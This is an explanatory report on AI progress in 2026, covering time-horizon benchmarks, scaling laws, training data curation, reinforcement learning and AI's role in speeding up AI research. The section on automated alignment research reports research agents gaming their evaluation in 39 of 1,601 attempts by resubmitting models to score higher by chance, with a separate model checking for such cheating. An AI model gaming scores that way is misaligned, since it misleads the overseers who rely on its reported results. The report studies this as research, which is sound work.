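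Very long tasks are the main problem. METR had few of them, and the times humans would need to complete them were often guesses, because timing people for weeks is expensive. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its updated collection had relatively few tasks too hard for the latest models. When a model passes almost every task, METR has to extrapolate from the curve to estimate where the model would start to fail. The longer tasks that METR added in November should help, but their human completion times are also estimates.

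Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes recent growth in time horizons more impressive, because it has come in the range where each tenfold increase is harder.

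Forecasters have tended to guess too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra had reached roughly 40 hours by September.

### Judgement and paid work

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did much worse on them. In one, the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

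Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its capabilities index, on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. This test comes much closer than most to measuring whether a model could do a job. However, it covers only one research organisation, and work that falls short of an employee's may still be useful, since a draft that needs an hour of corrections can save someone a day.

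*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers a wider range of work, with 240 projects collected from professional freelancers in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, but that score predates the 2026 models, so it is a poor guide to what AI can do now. The design is still good because each project is a complete piece of paid work.

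Some people who use AI for long engineering projects are far more enthusiastic. The newsletter Latent.Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra and ran more than 20 billion tokens (small chunks of text) through it. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called the model a fully capable AI engineer, able to train other models, debug entire systems and stay coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. This was not a controlled test, and the users chose their own tasks. Still, their experience suggests that models can handle more than short exercises. Models may be better suited to engineering than to Epoch AI's work because errors are obvious as soon as a program fails to run.

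Existing tests mostly don't measure learning on the job. A new employee gradually learns what clients want and which colleagues to ask, whereas a released model usually changes only when its developer trains it further. The model can keep notes, which may be enough for some jobs. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something new, but in short games rather than over months in one workplace.

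If human-level AI means only cognitive work, a model could qualify without being able to do physical tasks such as wiring a house. OpenAI's definition of AGI covers most "economically valuable work", and much of that work is physical. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that leading systems still had trouble reasoning about physical space and counting the objects in a picture, which would also be a handicap in many office jobs. Models have improved considerably since then.

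### Success half the time and success nearly every time

A 50% success rate is fine when a mistake does little harm and is easy to spot, but a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs a much higher rate. In February, when the leading 50% time horizon was about five hours, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour.

Figures from inside the companies are lower still. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) includes data on the company's own use of agents, and Google has also released some data on its use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these with an estimate of the time horizon at 80% success, extrapolated from Epoch AI's index. The estimate for the best model at the start of September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times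 Google's (about 9 minutes). Comparing the same models on both sides reduces the ratios to 33 and 41.

Naam concludes that the well-known charts badly mislead people about what AI can do. The gap is too large to ignore, but some of it probably has other causes. Real requests are often unclear, and some ask for things that can't work, so even an excellent employee might not complete 80% of them as written. Test designers usually remove such tasks.

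OpenAI's other figures suggest that the kind of task matters more than its length. Without human help, its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). That puts the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agents succeed half the time, near three hours, about 15 times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. With a slope of 1 in METR's formula, it would be only four times as long, so shortening a task helps much less than that slope would predict. Across different kinds of task, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model.

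METR's 50% and 80% time horizons used to grow at about the same rate but have recently diverged. A forum discussion, *METR Time Horizons*, raises the possibility that measurement noise has inflated the latest 50% figures. If so, the 80% figures are a more reliable measure of the trend.

### Which objections still hold

*Contamination* means that a model has seen a test's questions or answers during training, so its score partly reflects memory. The 2026 results have greatly weakened this objection to test scores. Claude could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because nobody had one, and the physics problems in TheoPhysEval were unpublished. Developers can still train a model on many similar problems, which may raise its scores more than its general ability.

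The objection to adapted setups is also somewhat weaker now. Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3 without one, so special software can't explain most of the progress since March. Businesses build software around the models they use, so an adapted score fairly measures what a model can do with good engineering. It is less fair as a comparison with people, who could solve the games without anyone rebuilding the test.

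The criticism that AI excels mainly where answers are easy to check has held up best. *Reinforcement learning*, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, works well when a computer can recognise success. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other work might not have sped up as much. The strongest results of 2026 fit this pattern, since they involved Lean proofs, which a computer can check, physics questions with right or wrong answers, and games with clear conditions for winning. The models did poorly at producing useful new evaluations and good philosophical arguments, for which no such check exists.

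AI's uneven abilities could make a race more dangerous. A developer can quickly tell whether a new model writes better code, but not whether it would behave well when unmonitored. If AI keeps improving fastest at work that computers can check, it may help developers build more capable models sooner than it helps them make those models safe.

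## How much progress comes from scale and how much from curated data

Developers can improve a model by training it with more computing power or on better data. A rival can't copy a data centre but may be able to copy a good way of choosing data, so the balance between computing power and data affects how long a leader can stay ahead. It also affects how soon anyone might reach human-level AI.

### What ten times more computing power buys

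A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. Researchers then measure its *error*, usually called loss, on text it hasn't seen. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula relating this error to the model's size, training data and computing power. The best known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's model Chinchilla:

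error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited data. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from many training runs.

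Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original constants fitted the data poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the original runs and got

error = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations. Because the two exponents are almost equal, a developer with ten times the computing power does best to make both the model and its training data about 3.16 times as large. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives:

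| | Chinchilla | 10 times the computing power | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Error from limited size | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.037 |
| Error from limited data | 0.075 | 0.049 | 0.032 |
| Total error | 1.974 | 1.921 | 1.886 |

A tenfold increase in computing power removes about a third of the avoidable error but less than 3% of the total error. Another tenfold increase removes a third of the avoidable error that remains, so each step takes ten times as much computing power as the one before and reduces error by less.

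Developers often use far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

### Why lower error isn't the same as more ability

An error of 1.974 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 13.9%, compared with 14.6% at an error of 1.921. Such a small difference can still matter because the error is averaged over every token, including many that hardly matter. For example, an author's choice between "big" and "large" is hard to predict and has little to do with a model's ability. Other tokens are more important, such as the digits in a calculation, where one mistake can make the result wrong.

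Small improvements can also add up over a long task. Raising a model's success rate per step from 90% to 95% triples its chance of getting a whole 20-step calculation right, from 12% to 36%.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used 809 models to directly estimate how computing power affects scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the computing power multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that scored 50% would then score 69%, while one that scored 90% would score 95%. The same increase in computing power can therefore look like a large or a small improvement, depending on how hard the test is for the model.

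Error also depends on the text used to measure it. A model trained on legal documents, for example, will predict legal documents well. So to compare two training sets fairly, researchers usually have to test what the resulting models can do.

### An experiment in which only the data changes

*Data curation* means choosing, filtering, mixing and producing a model's training data. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure its effect. They collected 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They fixed the training recipe at each of five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so that only the training data could change, and tested the resulting models on 53 tasks.

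Their 416 experiments covered each step of turning web pages into training text. The scores below are averages over 22 of the tasks, rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

1. **Extracting the text.** A web page contains menus, adverts and code as well as writing. With Common Crawl's own extracted text, a model of 1.4 billion parameters scored 20.7. With two better extraction tools, it scored 24.1 and 24.5.
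2. **Applying simple rules.** These remove obvious rubbish such as spam. Li and colleagues took their rules from an earlier dataset, RefinedWeb, which had beaten three others in their tests.
3. **Deduplication.** Copies of the same text encourage a model to memorise it and leave less room for variety. Two ways of finding copies gave scores within 0.2 points of each other, so Li and colleagues chose the one that coped better with very large datasets.
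4. **Filtering for quality.** A small program learns to tell examples of good text from random web pages, then grades every page. Keeping only the best pages raised the score from 27.5 to 30.2.
5. **Mixing.** Developers often add Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and computer code to web text. This raised the score of a weakly filtered dataset from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered that of the best dataset from 31.1 to 29.9.

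Li and colleagues tried several sets of "good" examples for the quality filter, using the larger, 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model scored 35.7 when the examples were Wikipedia articles and 41.0 when they were a mixture of answers to instructions and popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The researchers also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing text, which may be why developers test their data instead of relying on their own sense of what is good.

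The clearest comparison is with FineWeb-Edu, another carefully filtered dataset. Models of the same size got these scores on MMLU, an older and easier test than MMLU-Pro, on which guessing gives 25%:

| Training data | After about 140 billion tokens | After about 280 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 26.3% | 37.3% |
| Li and colleagues' dataset | 38.3% | 50.8% |

The better dataset produced a slightly higher score with half the training, so it was worth at least a doubling of computing power on this test. Memorised answers don't seem to explain the result, because their model's score rose slightly when Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with the test questions.

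They also trained a model for much longer, and it performed about as well across the 53 tasks as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much computing power. That comparison is less controlled, because Meta used its own training methods. The experiments also stopped at 7 billion parameters, far below the size of a frontier model. Rankings of datasets changed little between small and larger models, which is some reason to expect the results to hold for frontier models.

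*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) describes a method of choosing pretraining text to improve particular skills, based on which neurons the text activates in a small model. Other selection methods needed 1.27 to 2.42 times as much computing power to match its results.

Developers now test data changes much as Li and colleagues did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes trying each change on a "ladder" of increasingly large models and keeping it only if it saves computing power reliably across sizes. The small models also get a proportionally smaller pool of text. Otherwise, a very strict filter would look good in a small test, where fresh text is plentiful, but leave the full-sized model with too little fresh text.

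### When the human text runs out

Filtering improves the average quality of text by discarding most of it, which is a problem if text is scarce. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gives an 80% chance that developers would reach the point of using all of it between 2026 and 2032. Training small models for a very long time would bring the date forward.

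A developer can train a model on the same text more than once, though the model learns less from each repetition. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model only 5 billion tokens of human text. After three passes, further repetition made the model worse.

They then tried *synthetic text*, which is text written by a model. They had one model rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations, and they trained another on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. They counted the rewriting as part of the training budget. The best share of rewrites in the mixture rose from under 10% in their smallest runs to 32% in their largest.

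In the largest run, a student model trained on another model's rewrites predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, using about a tenth of the computing power. The rewriter was still slightly better on average, mainly because of its advantage on computer code. In a separate experiment, the rewriter was the same size as the student and had seen only the same 5 billion tokens. Training on its rewrites still beat the best result from human text alone, at every size tested up to 3 billion parameters. The rewriter had no outside facts to add, so the student presumably got more out of those already in the text.

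Not every kind of synthetic data helps. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested training models on artificial patterns before they see any real language. In every setting, using the same computing power on ordinary text would have worked at least as well. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that mixtures of synthetic and original web text consistently beat synthetic text alone, and that rewriting can make poor web pages useful. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that paraphrasing text works better than repeating it for small models with little data, but worse for larger models with more data.

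Companies are also buying text that was never public. By August 2026 the data supplier Mercor was offering failed or acquired start-ups up to several hundred thousand dollars for their code, emails, Slack messages and recorded meetings, according to Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据* (2026). Villalobos and colleagues had thought private messages were unlikely to be used on a large scale, because they raise legal problems and are scattered across many platforms.

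Human text is still limited, but developers have several ways to get more out of it, and they can pay for more. It is less certain how far these methods can go, because Roberts and colleagues' largest training run used less than a fiftieth of Chinchilla's computing power, and Chinchilla is itself tiny by 2026 standards.

### Tasks with automatic grading

A model can also learn from practice. In reinforcement learning with automatic grading, a developer supplies a task, an *environment* in which to attempt it, and a program that checks whether the attempt succeeded. For example, the environment might be a copy of some software with a bug, and the program might run tests that only a correct fix would pass. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

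Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described training on mathematics and code puzzles as a major new stage in 2025, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog. Models trained this way learned to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back when an approach failed, though nobody had shown them how.

Later stages of training have produced large gains. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its progress came entirely from these stages. Having models practice tasks also takes a lot of computing power, so the gains didn't come from data alone.

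Making the tasks has become an industry. Mercor pays lawyers, doctors and other experts to write and judge material, and about 91% of its revenue comes from companies that build large AI models. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). In China, a record of one user's actions in an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and a record of a complete piece of work for about 10,000 yuan, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (Huang and Wang, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu.

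Good graders are hard to make. Huang and Wang report that OpenAI stopped using the well-known coding test SWE-bench Verified after a check of 138 problems found serious faults in 59.4%. A faulty grader is worse in training than in a test, because the model learns to satisfy it.

Reinforcement learning also has no public scaling law as well established as Chinchilla's. The philosopher Toby Ord tried to infer one from OpenAI's published charts, and suggested that matching the gain from one generation of GPT to the next might take a million times more computing power for reinforcement learning. The models of 2026 have improved far more than his estimate would suggest, though better tasks and better pretraining may explain much of that.

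### Dividing the credit

Forecasters often divide AI progress into computing power and "algorithmic progress", which in practice means everything else. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of this algorithmic progress comes from better data. He based this mainly on experience and did not give detailed evidence.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, compared the gains from better data and better model recipes in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Patel's blog in September 2026. They chose a recipe and a public dataset to represent each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Switching from the oldest dataset to the newest improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in computing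 power, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest improved them as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

Multiplying those figures gives a 44-fold combined gain, but Patel and Han's yearly estimate for both improvements together compounds to only about 15-fold. The gains overlap, so the share credited to each improvement depends on which comes first. If a developer changes the data first, it gains a factor of 12, and the new recipe adds a further factor of about 1.25. If it changes the recipe first, it gains a factor of 3.7, and the new data adds a further factor of about 4. Data therefore accounts for between half and nine-tenths of the combined gain, measured in multiples of computing power.

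This result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han's largest compute budget was about one sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's. They note that small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large ones may benefit more from quantity. Many improvements to model recipes also keep enormous training runs from breaking down, which doesn't help in a small experiment.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked mainly at model recipes and found that scale matters a great deal. An earlier study had estimated that models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of about 3,360, nearly all of it from two changes:

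- The switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer that language models use today was worth a factor of 352.
- Dividing computing power between model size and data as Chinchilla did was worth a factor of 3.7.

Everything else they included contributed a factor of about 2.6. They did no experiments on data and estimated, largely from the results of Li and colleagues, that it contributed at most a factor of three. The transformer's gain was much smaller in small models, so to estimate it for the training runs in question, they had to extrapolate from experiments at least 100,000 times smaller.

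Changes whose benefits grow with scale favor the companies with the most computing power. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes newer changes of this kind, such as letting a model grow during training. It also agrees that data has been the main source of gains in pretraining efficiency for many years.

Mertens and colleagues, by contrast, attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to computing power. The computing power behind the best models in their data grew about 5,000-fold between 2022 and early 2025, while improvements shared across the industry were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in computing power. Below the frontier, they found large differences in skill. Some developers of small models needed up to 61 times less computing power than others to reach the same score, and even models from the same company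 could differ more than 40-fold.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Patel and Han held computing power fixed and asked what else had improved, while Mertens and colleagues asked why the best models, which had vastly more computing power, beat the rest. Mertens and colleagues also calculated computing power from model size and number of tokens, so they attribute gains from a larger dataset to computing power and only gains from a better dataset to skill. Their data ends in March 2025, before most of the spending on graded tasks.

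Nobody knows precisely how fast efficiency improves each year. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing power used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while efficiency has improved by a factor of two to six a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a yearly factor of about 3.5 from METR's time horizons, but with a confidence interval from about 2 to 37. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. It treats better data and changes that help more at larger scales as important causes, but leaves open whether they explain the whole gain.

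Computing power probably explains most of the improvement in models between 2022 and early 2025, and data explains much of the improvement at any given level of computing power. Data has probably become more important since then. Epoch AI notes that models improved during a year when training budgets grew little.

### The argument that models learn one skill at a time

Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if developers have to prepare special data for each new skill, models may not learn as people do. Developers were paying for environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, while people don't need a special training phase for every program they might use. Patel reasoned that all this preparation would soon be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. Otherwise, human-level AI was not imminent. Patel expected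 human-level AI within a decade or two.

Patel's best example is a biologist who had to judge whether dots on microscope slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and a job involves many such judgements a day, so building a training programme for every one would be impractical.

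The argument relies partly on inferring developers' expectations from their spending, and this inference is weak. A company might expect a breakthrough in learning within two years and still pay to make its model good at Excel now, because customers want that and a rival would otherwise provide it. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once instead of separately for each customer. But he is right that many skills are specific to one workplace, and no developer can prepare data for all of them.

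Whether models really learn one skill at a time is a separate question. The habits Karpathy described, such as breaking a problem into steps, are useful well beyond the puzzles that produced them. On the other hand, Li and colleagues acknowledged that models trained on their general web text were comparatively weak at code and mathematics. They pointed to earlier work in which data and training methods made for those subjects had improved models substantially. In Patel and Han's experiment, a diverse dataset that included patents, legal opinions and medical papers did worse on general questions than a much smaller set of ordinary web pages. Skills do transfer, but not so well that developers can ignore what is in the data. (Both experiments used small models, which may transfer less than large ones.)

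Results on new problems are stronger evidence against the sceptical case. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the high scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games both came after Patel's essay. But developers have done the most automatically graded training in mathematics, so the proof mainly shows that models can go far beyond their examples within a subject. The games are better evidence of general learning, although they are too short to show whether a model can improve at one job over several months.

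AI may also make its own training data. If a model could write the tasks, environments and graders for any new skill, it would matter much less that models learn skills separately. The experiments by Roberts and colleagues show that a model can improve by training on material that it or an equally capable model produced, without help from a stronger one. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that many past improvements in datasets are of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. But a model that writes its own graders needs a way to check that they are right, which is hard when they score judgements that even experts dispute, though easy when they only test whether a program runs.

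Patel's argument is now much weaker for work that computers can check, but it still holds for judgement and for knowledge that exists only inside one workplace. AI's gaps in those two areas would delay human-level AI as the term is normally used. They might delay recursive self-improvement less, because researchers can check a large part of AI research by running experiments. Patel, however, finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability.

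### What a competitor can copy

If computing power decides who leads, only a few companies can compete at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to computing power. A leader with far more chips than its rivals could slow down for a while without losing its lead, and outsiders could judge its position partly by looking at its data centres. For the same reason, every company has a motive to build more data centres.

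Data methods offer weaker protection against competitors. Li and colleagues published their entire dataset and method, and one of their smaller experiments takes only about 240 hours on a single H100 chip. Rival developers also share data suppliers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all customers of Mercor. Four terabytes of Mercor's data leaked in 2026, and Meta then suspended its work with the company. The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Some of those companies also sell them reinforcement learning environments.

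Patel doesn't expect one developer to pull far ahead of the rest, for a similar reason. Earlier advantages that were supposed to grow by themselves, such as data from chatbot users, have done little to reduce competition. He suggests that each discovery spreads through staff changing jobs, rumours and reverse engineering. Developers can resist this spread by buying exclusive rights to data, which Huang and Wang report is already happening. A company's records of how customers use its products are also harder to copy than a data filter.

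Easy copying makes a decisive lead less likely, which weakens one premise of the race argument. But it also keeps rivals close together, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cuts safety because a rival is close. Good data methods could also undermine a limit on computing power, since developers would keep building more capable models with the same number of chips.

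## Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

Rival developers stay close together because copying is easy, but recursive self-improvement could widen the gap between them. If two developers each double their models' research ability every six months and one is six months behind, the leader's models are twice as good. If AI then takes over the research and both developers start doubling every month, the same six-month gap makes the leader's models 64 times as good. There is also no obvious reason for recursive self-improvement to stop at human level.

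Developers already compete to build this loop. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He also said he was not implying that greatly accelerating research was right for the field. He thus came close to admitting that rivalry shapes what OpenAI works on, though the company also hopes that automated researchers will help with alignment.

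### What the developers count

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Neither figure measures progress. If Claude wrote all the code but engineers spent all the time they saved checking it, AI's share of the code would be 100% and the next model would arrive no sooner. AI also makes code so easy to produce that people write more of it, including tools they would once have done without. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

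In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to compare how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview to how much they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

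OpenAI mostly reports how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth were using more than $7,000. High usage could mean that the agents are doing valuable work or that they keep starting over. OpenAI's data on supervision is more informative. Over the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

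METR's November estimate, that help from AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, is the closest of these figures to a measure of progress. It is also the smallest. Engineers add eight times as much code, researchers think they produce four times as much, and the models improve about twice as fast. (The figures come from different months, so the comparison is rough.)

### Why the whole speeds up less than the parts

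A research project might take 20 weeks, with ten spent writing code and ten spent waiting for training runs. If AI made the coding ten times as fast, the project would still take 11 weeks, a speedup of only about 1.8 times. Even if the coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

This is *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share not sped up + share sped up ÷ speed-up of that share)

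| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times as fast | That share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast overall | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

By this formula, making 57% of the work eight times as fast would double the overall speed, so Anthropic's eightfold figure and METR's twofold one could both be right.

In the table, automating 95% of tasks instead of 80% raises the maximum speedup from five times to 20. At Anthropic, once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became the new bottleneck. Claude now reviews proposed changes too, and Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. The steps AI can't take over therefore limit how far the loop can go.

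### Research with a score to beat

AI does best when a computer can check whether an experiment worked. Anthropic gives each new model some code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how slow the original code was, so Anthropic can't necessarily train its real models 52 times as fast.

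Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried the same approach on safety. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to reduce it in a small open model:

1. An agent reads earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
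2. A separate copy of Claude checks the code for cheating.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. An evaluator scores the model on several tests and rejects it if its general abilities have clearly got worse.
5. The agents share the result and try again.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing a method for one of seven failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

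That contest favored the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The result better supports the claim that cheap trial and error can work without much human insight when the score is reliable. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

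In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This is a small example of an AI model helping with the safety training of a more capable one. But the audit covered only those ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

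The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might do more damage. They also expect alignment research to speed up less than capability research, because serious failures may appear only after days of work and are harder to score.

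### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on open-ended research with what they call *shadow evaluations*. They gave an AI agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. Researchers who had written the paper, and had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

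They did this for two papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has become too different from the data the model was built for. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The reviewers rejected both, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

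The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost everything that broke, although nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Their first ideas also resembled the human authors' own. But they lacked judgement about what to do when an idea failed. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a handful of detectors on artificial data, then concluded that no such detector could work. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

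AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up its budget in about two days and made most of the same mistakes.

Two questions and five runs, including two pilots, are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. No human researcher attempted either question under the same six-day deadline, so we don't know how a person would have done. The team's leaders include Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt that runaway superintelligence is near, as the paper discloses. The reviews are negative enough that bias probably didn't decide the result, but we can't tell from them how often agents would fail on less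 ambitious research.

Newer models have since overtaken both. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. The newer models seem to have similar weaknesses, since their results in November were poor on Hong's test of real work and on METR's tasks that depend on judgement.

### Choosing what to try

Researchers often call the missing ability *taste*, meaning a sense of which problems and methods are worth the time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on one part of this ability, using 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals and discussed their disagreements, and the models had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

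Guessing would score 50%, and a human researcher would agree with the preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points, so it is uncertain whether even Fable 5 did better than guessing.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests how well AI models' research ideas match what scientists go on to do. Six models read the research available in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compares with papers published in 2026. The models could identify the topics that researchers took up but rarely the specific approaches. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, they rated those that matched no human paper lowest, which suggests that the unusual ideas were generally not good ones that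 researchers had missed.

Anthropic got more encouraging results when it tested whether models could improve on its researchers' decisions. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. So Claude is getting better at avoiding some human mistakes but is still far from replacing a researcher who is on the right track.

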